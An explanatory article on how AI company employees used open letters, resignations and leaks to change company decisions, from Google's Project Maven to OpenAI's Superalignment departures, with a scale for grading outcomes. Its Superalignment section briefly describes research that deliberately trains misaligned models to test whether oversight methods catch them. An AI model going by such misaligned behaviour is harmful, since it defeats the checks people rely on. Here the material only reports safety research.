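# When employees' open letters and resignations changed what AI companies did

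## How employees can press an AI company, and how to tell whether it worked

Since 2018, employees of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have repeatedly tried to change what those companies do. They have objected in staff chats, signed open letters, resigned in public, leaked documents, and gone to regulators and courts. Google's staff made the first widely noticed attempts. Later ones came largely from employees of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

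"Insider voice" here means criticism and demands from current or former employees, whether made inside the company or in public. Its results have varied widely. Sometimes a company rewrote a contract or let one lapse, and sometimes it issued a statement and carried on, or dismissed the critics. When a company did change course, customers, lawmakers and journalists had often been pushing for the same change, so it is hard to say how much the employees achieved.

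### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes two ways people can respond when a firm, school or state they depend on gets worse. His later summary, *Exit and voice* (2008), defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication. An employee exits by resigning. Voice ranges from grumbling to a manager to protesting in public, and it carries more information than exit because the person speaking gives reasons. Loyalty is the attachment that makes someone stay and argue for longer than the pros and cons alone would suggest.

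Easy exit discourages voice, because fewer people bother to argue when they could leave instead. But the possibility of leaving also gives an argument its force, since managers can ignore a critic who has nowhere else to go. Voice therefore works best while the critic could leave but hasn't. Once she leaves, she can no longer threaten to, and the organisation has lost somebody who knew what was wrong with it. The 1970 book illustrates this with a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools. Administrators can see that pupils are leaving, but the parents who could have said exactly where the school had failed are no longer there to complain, and it stays bad.

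The same could happen at an AI company if everyone who worried about safety resigned. But exit does not always weaken voice. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration led people who wanted to remain in the country to protest in the streets, and Hirschman revised his account in 1993 to include this possibility. Something similar happened on a small scale at Anthropic in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. As Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

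Hirschman was thinking first of customers, and shopkeepers seldom resent a loyal customer who complains. But a manager may well take an employee's complaint as disloyalty, so the employees most attached to the company can end up saying the least.

### The forms of pressure and what they cost

Objecting internally is the easiest course. An employee asks a hard question at a staff meeting or posts on Slack, the workplace chat service, and colleagues can join in within minutes. Management can ignore them with little consequence, but it can also give way without losing face. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely,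 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages, explicitly credits the employees.

An open letter spreads the risk, because a company can punish one critic far more easily than several hundred. But future employers can still look up who signed. Some letters allow anonymous signatures, which protects signatories but means readers have to trust the organisers to verify who signed. Letters also need wording that everyone will sign, which tends to make the demands vaguer.

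An employee who resigns in public gives up a salary, any unvested equity, and a place in the discussion, and can do it only once. Leaking documents gives outsiders evidence rather than one person's account, but it usually breaks a confidentiality agreement and can lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. Even a disputed accusation of mishandling information can end a job. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on that ground in October 2026, and they warned of a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026).

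A complaint to a regulator may bring the employee under whistleblower law, which forbids employers to punish people for reporting specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, and private companies build most of the large models. An employee can also sue, or ask a judge to consider her views in somebody else's case. Going to court is the slowest and most expensive route, and most filings are public, but a court, unlike a letter, can compel a company to answer.

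*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation, with the range reflecting cases where the facts are unclear. Between 43% and 57% suffered harm to their careers, and four received death threats. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider, so people seem to turn to outsiders as internal channels fail them.

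These figures may not be typical, because the sample contains only well-known cases in which the whistleblower got the information out, and famous cases may be unusually bitter. The rates also describe whole cases, so they cannot show whether a leak is riskier for the whistleblower than a complaint to a regulator. Someone who signs a letter alongside a thousand colleagues presumably faces less risk than the people in this sample did.

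### Why a company might listen

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) takes its definition of bargaining power from labour economics. A side's power depends on how much it can hurt its opponent by refusing a deal and how well it can bear the damage that the refusal does to itself. Belfield judged that four of the five conditions affecting this power favoured AI workers. Their employers' products need constant upkeep, and many of those employers sell to the public, which makes them sensitive to bad publicity. This applies more to Google than to Palantir, which relies on large clients. Replacements were hard to find. Demand for specialists exceeded supply. Workers were also fairly willing to act together or quit. In a small British survey from 2019, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.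 The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements.

Belfield's main doubt was whether the scarcity of AI specialists would last, since universities were training many more people. It has lasted at the top of the field. In 2018, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. By 2025, Curi reports, competition between companies had pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Researchers whom a rival would hire immediately hardly need to say that they could leave. That gives them leverage that contractors who label training data lack, although the term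 "employees" covers both groups.

A company known for ignoring its own scientists also has a harder time recruiting new ones, and may have to pay them more.

Insiders also know things that nobody else does. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, their own rules for keeping the dangers of their models to an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that the people who carry out such a framework know far more about whether the company follows it than essentially anyone else, including customers, governments and the company's own board. The gap may be widening. Frazier (2026) warned in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as the companies draw professors and students out of universities, society risks losing the expertise to govern what they build.

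Because of this knowledge, reporters and lawmakers pay attention when an AI researcher speaks, and their attention further harms the company. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner.

### What holds employees back

Money is the most obvious restraint. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation as equity, a share in the company's value that vests (is earned) in stages over several years. Employees who leave normally lose whatever hasn't vested. For example, if an engineer has a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years and resigns after eighteen months, she keeps $750,000 and gives up $1.25 million.

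The $750,000 is also not cash yet. While the company remains private, she cannot sell her shares on a stock exchange and may have to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees can turn their equity into cash. The company generally has a large say in who may take part, so it can keep some hold over a person who left years ago by shutting her out of the sale. It can also keep that hold through a clawback, which takes back pay or equity she has already earned. OpenAI's exit contracts, which the company abandoned in May 2024, relied on this kind of hold. It has probably loosened for the most prized researchers, since Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among their perks.

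Two kinds of contract clauses can limit what an employee may say, even after she leaves the company. A non-disclosure clause forbids her to reveal confidential information, such as the test results of an unreleased model. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if what she says is true and already public.

Employees may also stay silent to protect their chances of getting another job. Few companies build the most advanced models, and their staff know one another, so they soon hear who has gone to the press. Homewood and colleagues, writing about what staff might hide from an outside reviewer, add that employees may fear reprisal from peers as well as managers, or believe that speaking up will change nothing. They also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward. A rising company valuation is such a reward, since everyone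 with equity gains from it.

The last restraint is the argument that a safety researcher should stay and keep some influence, because the company may replace anyone who resigns with someone less worried. Many conscientious people find this persuasive, and the school example gives it real support. But it can also justify staying silent forever, because each objection risks the influence the researcher is staying to protect.

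### Grading what the company did

A five-grade scale makes the outcomes of different cases comparable. The examples in the table below use a hypothetical case in which staff have asked for a safety hotline that bypasses their managers.

| Grade, from lowest to highest | What it would look like |
|---|---|
| No response or punishment | Management ignores the request, or disciplines the people who made it |
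| A statement | The chief executive says that the company takes safety concerns seriously |
| A promise | The company says that it will open a hotline by the summer |
| A written or practical change | The company issues a hotline policy and hires someone to run it |
| A change that outsiders have confirmed and that is still in force | A year later, a regulator or auditor finds the hotline open and in use |

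The two highest grades are for concrete changes to a contract, policy, budget or practice that an outsider could in principle check. Silence and punishment share the lowest grade because neither moves the company towards the demand, although they feel very different to the employee. If a company grants a request but dismisses the person who made it, both need recording.

Promises rank below changes partly because many are too vague for a reviewer to tell whether the company kept them. Homewood and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 safety rules, which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative".

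Confirmation can come from a regulator, a court, a journalist with documents, or a third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation such as METR that tests a company's models or investigates its incidents. Outside confirmation is much stronger evidence than the company's own word, but any of these sources can be wrong. A reviewer whom the company pays has a reason to be lenient, as Homewood and colleagues acknowledge, and one who sees only selected files may approve something that doesn't work.

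### Crediting the employees

A high grade means only that the company changed, and participants often disagree about whether employees caused the change. In 2026 OpenAI moved from resisting AI regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped bring about this shift. A company spokesperson said that what OpenAI sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Other sources said executives had adapted to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and preferred to shape rules they now thought inevitable. These accounts may all be partly right.

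Four questions help to judge whether employees' pressure changed what a company did. Did the change match the demand? If the company granted an unusual, specific request, it probably got the idea from the employees, but almost any change would match a vague demand. How soon did the change come? A reversal within days suggests that the employees caused it, unless the company had already scheduled it. A delay is weaker evidence that they didn't, since the company may have had to wait for a contract to expire. What other pressure was the company under from customers, lawmakers, courts, investors or the press? Would the change probably have happened anyway? Rival companies are the best available comparison, because they face much the same outside pressure, often without a similar staff revolt.

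Public cases also give a skewed picture of employee pressure. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their whistleblower sample leaves out people who reported to no effect and people who never reported. The public record of employee pressure at AI companies has the same gaps, and it also misses private successes, such as when a manager quietly drops a plan after two engineers object.

The questions can be applied to an invented AI company, Larkfield, which sells a tutoring chatbot to schools. On 3 March, 120 of its employees publish a letter asking it to publish safety test results before each release and to let an outside evaluator repeat the tests. Two days later the chief executive welcomes the debate, which is a statement. On 20 March the company says it will publish more about its testing, which is a promise. On 2 June it adopts a written policy of publishing results within 30 days after each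 release. A year later, it has released three models, and anyone can see that it published the results for each on time. The policy earns the highest grade, but only for publication, because nobody outside the company has checked whether the results are accurate. Larkfield has not acted on the request for an outside evaluator.

The employees seem to deserve less credit than that grade suggests. They asked for results before release, but the company chose a limit of 30 days after. Lawmakers had introduced a bill with the same limit in April, and Larkfield's largest customer had been asking for test results since February. Two competitors, whose staff wrote no letter, adopted the same rule in June and July. The letter may have brought the policy forward by a few weeks, but Larkfield would probably have adopted it anyway.

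Suppose instead that Larkfield had agreed to publish before release, that its competitors had published nothing, and that Larkfield had told managers in a leaked memo of 10 March to draft a policy "in response to the staff letter". The bill and the customer would still be possible reasons for the change. But the employees would have a strong claim to have caused it, because the bill wouldn't explain the stricter timing or why Larkfield acted alone.

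## Early cases at Google and OpenAI, 2018 to 2023

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to have software sort through the images its drones collect. Google joined that September on an 18-month contract held through ECS Federal, a Virginia company. According to The Intercept (2018), the military wanted help interpreting the output of 1,100 drones to better target air strikes on the Islamic State. Google's executives played the contract down as a $9 million deal, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

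Many Google employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, shortly before the press did. By 4 April, more than 3,100 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to cancel Maven, and to adopt and enforce a public policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (The Washington Times, 2018). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 70,000 employees at the time, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*, so the signatories were a little over 4% of the workforce. They included dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018).

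Management first responded within about ten days, when Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. Fortune (2018) reported that she was sorry Google had signed the contract without such principles. Greene and others also held sessions at which supporters and opponents of Maven debated it in front of colleagues.

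By May the principles still hadn't appeared, and about a dozen employees resigned. Gizmodo (2018) described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some objected to any use of AI in drone warfare. Others complained that executives had become less open with staff and less willing to listen. One saw little reason to stay at a company they could no longer recommend to job seekers. Nearly 4,000 people had now signed the petition, but Google kept defending the contract. The company said its software only flagged images for a human to review and was open source, so the military could keep using it even if Google withdrew.

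On 1 June, 58 days after the letter became public, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. By then the petition had passed 4,600 signatures, and at least 13 people had resigned, according to Firstpost. Greene gave staff two different explanations. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reported that she said the backlash had been bad for the company. But The Washington Times (2018) also quoted her as saying "we've always said this was an 18-month contract", which implied that Google was just keeping to its schedule.

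The first explanation is more believable. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a major push by Greene to sell cloud services to the government, and companies don't usually give up work that they expect to grow nearly thirtyfold. Google had a commercial reason to renew, so the employees have a strong claim to have caused the decision. They had help from more than 700 academics, who signed their own letter, and from reporters, who kept publishing damaging details, including the $250 million forecast the day before Greene's announcement. But much of that reporting drew on internal emails and on what employees had told journalists.

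The staff got most of their first demand, although Google kept working on Maven for another nine months. They got less of their second, which was for a ban on warfare technology that Google would enforce. In the AI Principles it published later in June, Google ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", along with surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. These limits were much narrower than the ban employees had asked for. Google could even have argued that Maven was acceptable under the new rules, since a person reviewed every image the software flagged. The company also gave no outsider the power to check whether it followed them.

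The principles seem to have influenced at least one later decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a giant Pentagon cloud contract, though it had looked like a leading contender. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so it might well have lost anyway.

### Dragonfly and the walkout

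In August 2018 employees learned that Google had been secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Belfield quotes an email in which two anonymous employees shared the letter and complained that fighting one project after another "amounts to unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their complaint was fair, because the Maven protest had ended one contract but had given employees no right to hear about later projects before they leaked.

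Google eventually abandoned Dragonfly. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, one of its vice-presidents, told a US Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project. By then Mike Pence, the US vice-president, had publicly called on Google to end it, so the employees can claim only part of the credit.

The largest protest at Google in 2018 was over the company's handling of sexual harassment and misconduct, not AI. About 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day in November. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, whose contracts had required them to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Employees could confirm the change by reading their contracts. Contractors who joined the walkout didn't get the same concession.

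More than four times as many people joined the walkout as signed the Maven petition. This is probably because harassment could affect anyone at Google, whatever their job or politics, while some employees were happy for the company to work with the military.

### Belfield's explanation, and its limits

In an analysis published in February 2020, fairly soon after these successes, Belfield attributed AI workers' bargaining power largely to their scarcity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had made much the same point in 2019, advising researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand.

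Belfield adds two ideas from political science. The first is the epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Such groups have most influence when an issue is new, technical and uncertain, because decision-makers then need someone to explain it. Nuclear strategists had this role before the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The second is the veto player, anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Google's management and the Pentagon seem to have assumed that military AI needed only their own consent, and they learned from Maven that it also needed the consent of the people who would build it.

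Employees can block a project by refusing to work on it, but refusing is much less useful for making a company do something new, such as opening itself to outside inspection. This may be why the Google employees who opposed Project Maven had more success on the contract than on the policy.

Belfield saw other ways the employees' position might weaken, besides the growing supply of specialists. Newcomers who hadn't spent years at the same small conferences might not share the older researchers' views. If companies moved from research towards routine implementation, they would need fewer rare skills. The Pentagon was drafting its own ethical principles, which might make some researchers more willing to work with it. And as debates about AI became more settled and more partisan, experts would have less influence over them. Belfield thought the employees' opportunity for influence might be shrinking,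 though it was unlikely to disappear.

Scarce skills cannot fully explain why some employee protests succeeded. Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce also depended on skilled engineers, and in 2018 their employees published open letters protesting the companies' work for US immigration and border agencies, but Belfield does not count these among the clear successes.

### Google refuses, 2020

In June 2020, after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, Google employees asked the company to stop selling its technology to police forces. Google refused, and Fortune (2020) quotes a spokeswoman saying that products such as Gmail and Google Cloud would remain available to governments, "including police departments". Pichai had announced a $175 million package for Black businesses and job seekers the week before, but the employees wanted Google to give up a class of customers. This was a bigger request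 than letting a single contract expire, and it concerned ordinary products that no team had to build specially for the police.

The dispute over Timnit Gebru that December was more personal. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on AI ethics at Google, had written a paper with other researchers about the risks of large language models, which now run chatbots. The paper discussed the environmental cost of training them, the social biases they absorb from their data, and people's tendency to assume that fluent text reflects understanding (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*). A manager told the Google researchers to retract the paper or take their names off it.

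Gebru asked to talk it over and said she would leave at some later point unless Google gave its reasons and dealt with her concerns. Google refused her conditions and said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned, only said that she might leave later, and that Google had fired her. They also disagreed about the paper. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that it ignored too much relevant work, including recent gains in energy efficiency.

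More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, but she did not get her job back. About two months later Google dismissed Mitchell, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security rules. Feldman and colleagues suspect from the timing that the company looked for a reason to dismiss her. Others outside Google also took Gebru's side. The first chapter of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2021) calls her departure a firing. Gebru and Mitchell's paper came out in 2021, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

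A threat to leave can be weak when only one person makes it. Gebru offered her resignation as leverage, and Google could accept it at once because it was prepared to lose her. Her colleagues protested afterward, without a credible threat that many of them would also leave. To satisfy them, Google would also have had to overrule its own managers in public, whereas with Maven it only had to let a contract expire.

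### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

Three years later almost the entire staff of OpenAI threatened to leave together. OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit board controlled the company. The board had a duty to put its mission of benefiting humanity first, and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Feldman and colleagues cite reports that board members had worried about Altman's push to commercialise the technology quickly despite the risks.

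The crisis lasted four days. Most of the sequence below comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The account of Saturday's events comes from Farnam Street, which interviewed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the account of Altman's return comes from The Information.

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as a director. Brockman resigns from the company. Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive. |
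| Saturday 18 November | Altman's allies meet at his house and plan a backup company, "Phoenix". |
| Sunday 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offers to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who want to join them. |
| Monday 20 November | Staff circulate a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstates Altman and resigns. |
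| Tuesday 21 November | Altman returns as chief executive late in the evening. |

Employees signed quickly. Tech Monitor (2023) reported early on that 505 of about 700 employees had signed, and by the end of Monday 747 of 770 had, or 97%. Feldman and colleagues give a lower figure of 91%, which probably reflects a count from earlier in the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), though nobody seriously disputes that the great majority signed.

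Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was among them, although he was a director who had helped dismiss Altman. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change his mind. Brockman later described Sutskever's public reversal as the moment that changed everything.

The employees got nearly everything they wanted. Altman came back, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, though the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Altman was still chief executive in 2026, which makes this one of the most durable successes of employee pressure at any AI company.

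Investors also wanted Altman back, which makes it harder to say who brought about his return. Some were considering legal action, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was trying to arrange his return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to back Altman wherever he worked. Customers had started to ask about rival products. But the investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and a lawsuit would have taken months, while the staff could have left within days. According to The Irish Times, the directors were still prepared on Monday to find out whether people would really quit. By the following night they had given in.

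### Why nearly everyone signed

Some employees admired Altman, and many were angry at how the board had treated him. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was in the last stages of a tender offer that would let staff sell shares at a price valuing the company at $86 billion. Clark and colleagues reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the deal to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman, but it was back on once he returned.

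The buyers planned to purchase up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would come to about $1.3 million each. The real distribution would have been very uneven, and former employees and other investors could sell too. But for many of the letter's signers, the sale must have been worth more than several years' salary.

Wccftech, summarising a Business Insider report, says that some employees also felt pressured to sign, and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, since most of them didn't want to work there. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, also said there had been pressure. He agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign, objecting that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. The blogger thezvi writes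 in *OpenAI #8* that many of those who had not signed were gone six months later. They may have left because they disliked the company's direction, or because colleagues made them unwelcome. Either way, employees who expected Altman to win had good reason to sign.

The OpenAI letter was very different from the ones at Google. Employees who signed the Maven letter were criticising their own management and stood to gain nothing personally. At OpenAI, the senior executives signed too, a large company had promised everyone a job, and most of the staff would be richer if the demand succeeded, so signing was safer than refusing.

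Employees act together most easily when their convictions, finances and immediate bosses all favour the same thing, and when one simple decision would settle the matter. This makes it less surprising that the most forceful threat to resign in the industry's history served to restore a chief executive. Requests for more caution seldom meet those conditions. They may delay a product or reduce the value of everyone's shares, they often set staff against management, and reasonable people disagree about what the company should do. The OpenAI letter suggests Belfield was right about how much power AI workers have. But they can use that power only when they agree, and in November 2023 they used it against directors whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit.

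### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google's pledges on weapons and surveillance lasted six years and eight months. The company removed them from its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, according to TechRadar. In a post that day, Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google had written the pledges itself and had signed no agreement to keep them, so it could remove them without asking its employees or anyone else.

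Staff were also in a weaker position to object than in 2018. For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed a namesake, Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven. Laura Nolan said that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. She added that staff had never been well organised because employers had usually treated them well. Her claim that workers are weaker is hard to reconcile with the enormous pay packages the best AI researchers now receive. The most likely explanation is that a few hundred specialists have gained leverage while ordinary engineers, who provide most of the signatures on any large petition, have lost it.

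Competition has also changed the argument. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's. When hundreds of Google employees opposed a new military contract, managers could therefore reply that refusing it would only put the company at a disadvantage.

Google also learned from the 2018 Maven protest, in which employees found one another through internal mailing lists and an internal social network. According to Laura Nolan, the company has since closed many of those lists and shut down the network.

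## The Superalignment resignations of May 2024 and later safety departures

Six months after almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless Sam Altman came back, the two leaders of its Superalignment team resigned. No mass letter supported them. Only one of them stated a complaint, which was about priorities and resources, and the board could not settle that with a single vote.

### The 20% pledge

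OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Its job was to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would do what people intend. At the time, companies relied heavily on human judgments to correct a model's behaviour, and OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work. To build it, the team would use AI systems to help judge other systems' answers and search models for signs of bad behaviour. The team would also train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them.

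This takes a great many chips, so OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem ("compute" means computing power). Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead the team.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and excluded any it acquired later. If the company had secured 100 units by then, used 100 in the first year, and doubled its use every year after that, it would have used 1,500 units over four years, and the pledged 20 would have been 1.3% of the total.

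The pledge was also vague. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the alignment problem, not specifically to the team, and expected "many teams" to work on it, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

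### What the team received

Kahn interviewed six people familiar with the team's work, and all said the team got nothing close to 20%. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed each quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but executives routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity. They may well have favored the team, but OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions or give its own figure.

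Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, later put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. That is consistent with the reading of the pledge in which nearly everything comes in the fourth year. But this reading gives OpenAI only a weak argument that it had not yet broken its word by May 2024, because it refused even modest requests and then dissolved the team about two years before the fourth year would have begun. OpenAI could still have spent the computing power through other teams, and US senators later asked whether it intended to.

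In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, the quarrel between Sutskever and Altman explains less of it than it seems to, and OpenAI had promised more than it was willing to provide.

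### The resignations

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. He said he was confident that, under Altman, Greg Brockman and Murati, the company would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. Leike announced his own departure the same day with two words, "I resigned". Fortune (2024) treated his resignation as the latest sign that OpenAI was losing its safety staff.

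Leike explained his resignation in a thread on Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at the company. The blogger thezvi reproduces it in full in *OpenAI: Exodus*. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time and had reached a "breaking point". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and the effects on society. His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Over the years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

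In Hirschman's terms, Sutskever chose exit and kept any criticism to himself, while Leike combined exit with voice, using his departure to draw attention to his criticism. Goldman (2024) noted that Leike ended by telling the remaining staff he was counting on them to change the culture. He did not ask for a new committee, a law or a change of chief executive.

Others had already left OpenAI. William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024 and declined to say why. In April OpenAI dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information. Daniel Kokotajlo left that month too, because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Thezvi counts seven safety researchers whom OpenAI lost in six months, including Sutskever and Leike. A person with inside knowledge of the company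 told Vox that employees' trust in Altman had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

By late August, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman had also left, according to Fortune (2024). Schulman's exit was particularly awkward for OpenAI because he had taken over Leike's role only three months before. Kokotajlo told the magazine that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI were gone. This was a critic's own count, but the named departures make it plausible.

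Not everyone blamed the company. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people who gather around a belief in some coming evil push one another towards extremes, become toxic to the organisation that pays them, and leave. The Decoder, which quotes LeCun, also considers the theory that OpenAI's managers had decided AGI was further off than the safety team believed and cut the team's resources accordingly. Schulman's public statements that AGI could come soon make that theory less likely. LeCun's account might explain why executives stopped listening to the team, but not why they had promised it so much computing power.

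### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI first disbanded the Superalignment team. It told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company, and reporters knew by the Friday Leike posted his thread. The five-grade scale has no grade for a change opposite to the one the critic wanted, so the dissolution must get the lowest grade, which also covers silence and punishment.

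Altman quickly replied to Leike on X, writing "He's right we have a lot more to do" and adding that the company was committed to doing it. The next day he and Brockman published a longer response that listed past work, such as the Preparedness Framework and the precautions OpenAI took with GPT-4. They said that future systems would need rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", and that they didn't mind if safety work delayed some releases. They did not mention the 20% pledge or say what would happen to the team's research. The remark about delays came closest to a promise, but it included no condition that an outsider could check.

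On 21 May OpenAI (2024) published another statement, a summary of its safety practices for an international AI summit in Seoul. It described safety as work that had always happened across the whole company. This description was convenient for OpenAI, which had just closed a specialised team, though the company probably chose the date because of the summit.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives took staff questions at the regular weekly meeting on 22 May about the company's exit contracts and a ChatGPT voice that resembled the actress Scarlett Johansson's. The article mentions no discussion of compute. By the next day OpenAI had confirmed that it was dropping the contract wording its staff objected to. A company gives up very little by removing a clause, whereas any chips that Superalignment used were unavailable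 to product teams.

OpenAI (2024) announced the first new institution, a Safety and Security Committee of its board, on 28 May, eleven days after Leike's thread. The committee's membership and powers have changed considerably since.

| Date | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, plus five senior employees | Makes recommendations to the full board |
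| June to August 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, join | No announced change |
| 16 September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | Can delay a release, along with the full board |
| 28 October 2025 | The chair may no longer sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company | Can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
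| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joins | No announced change |

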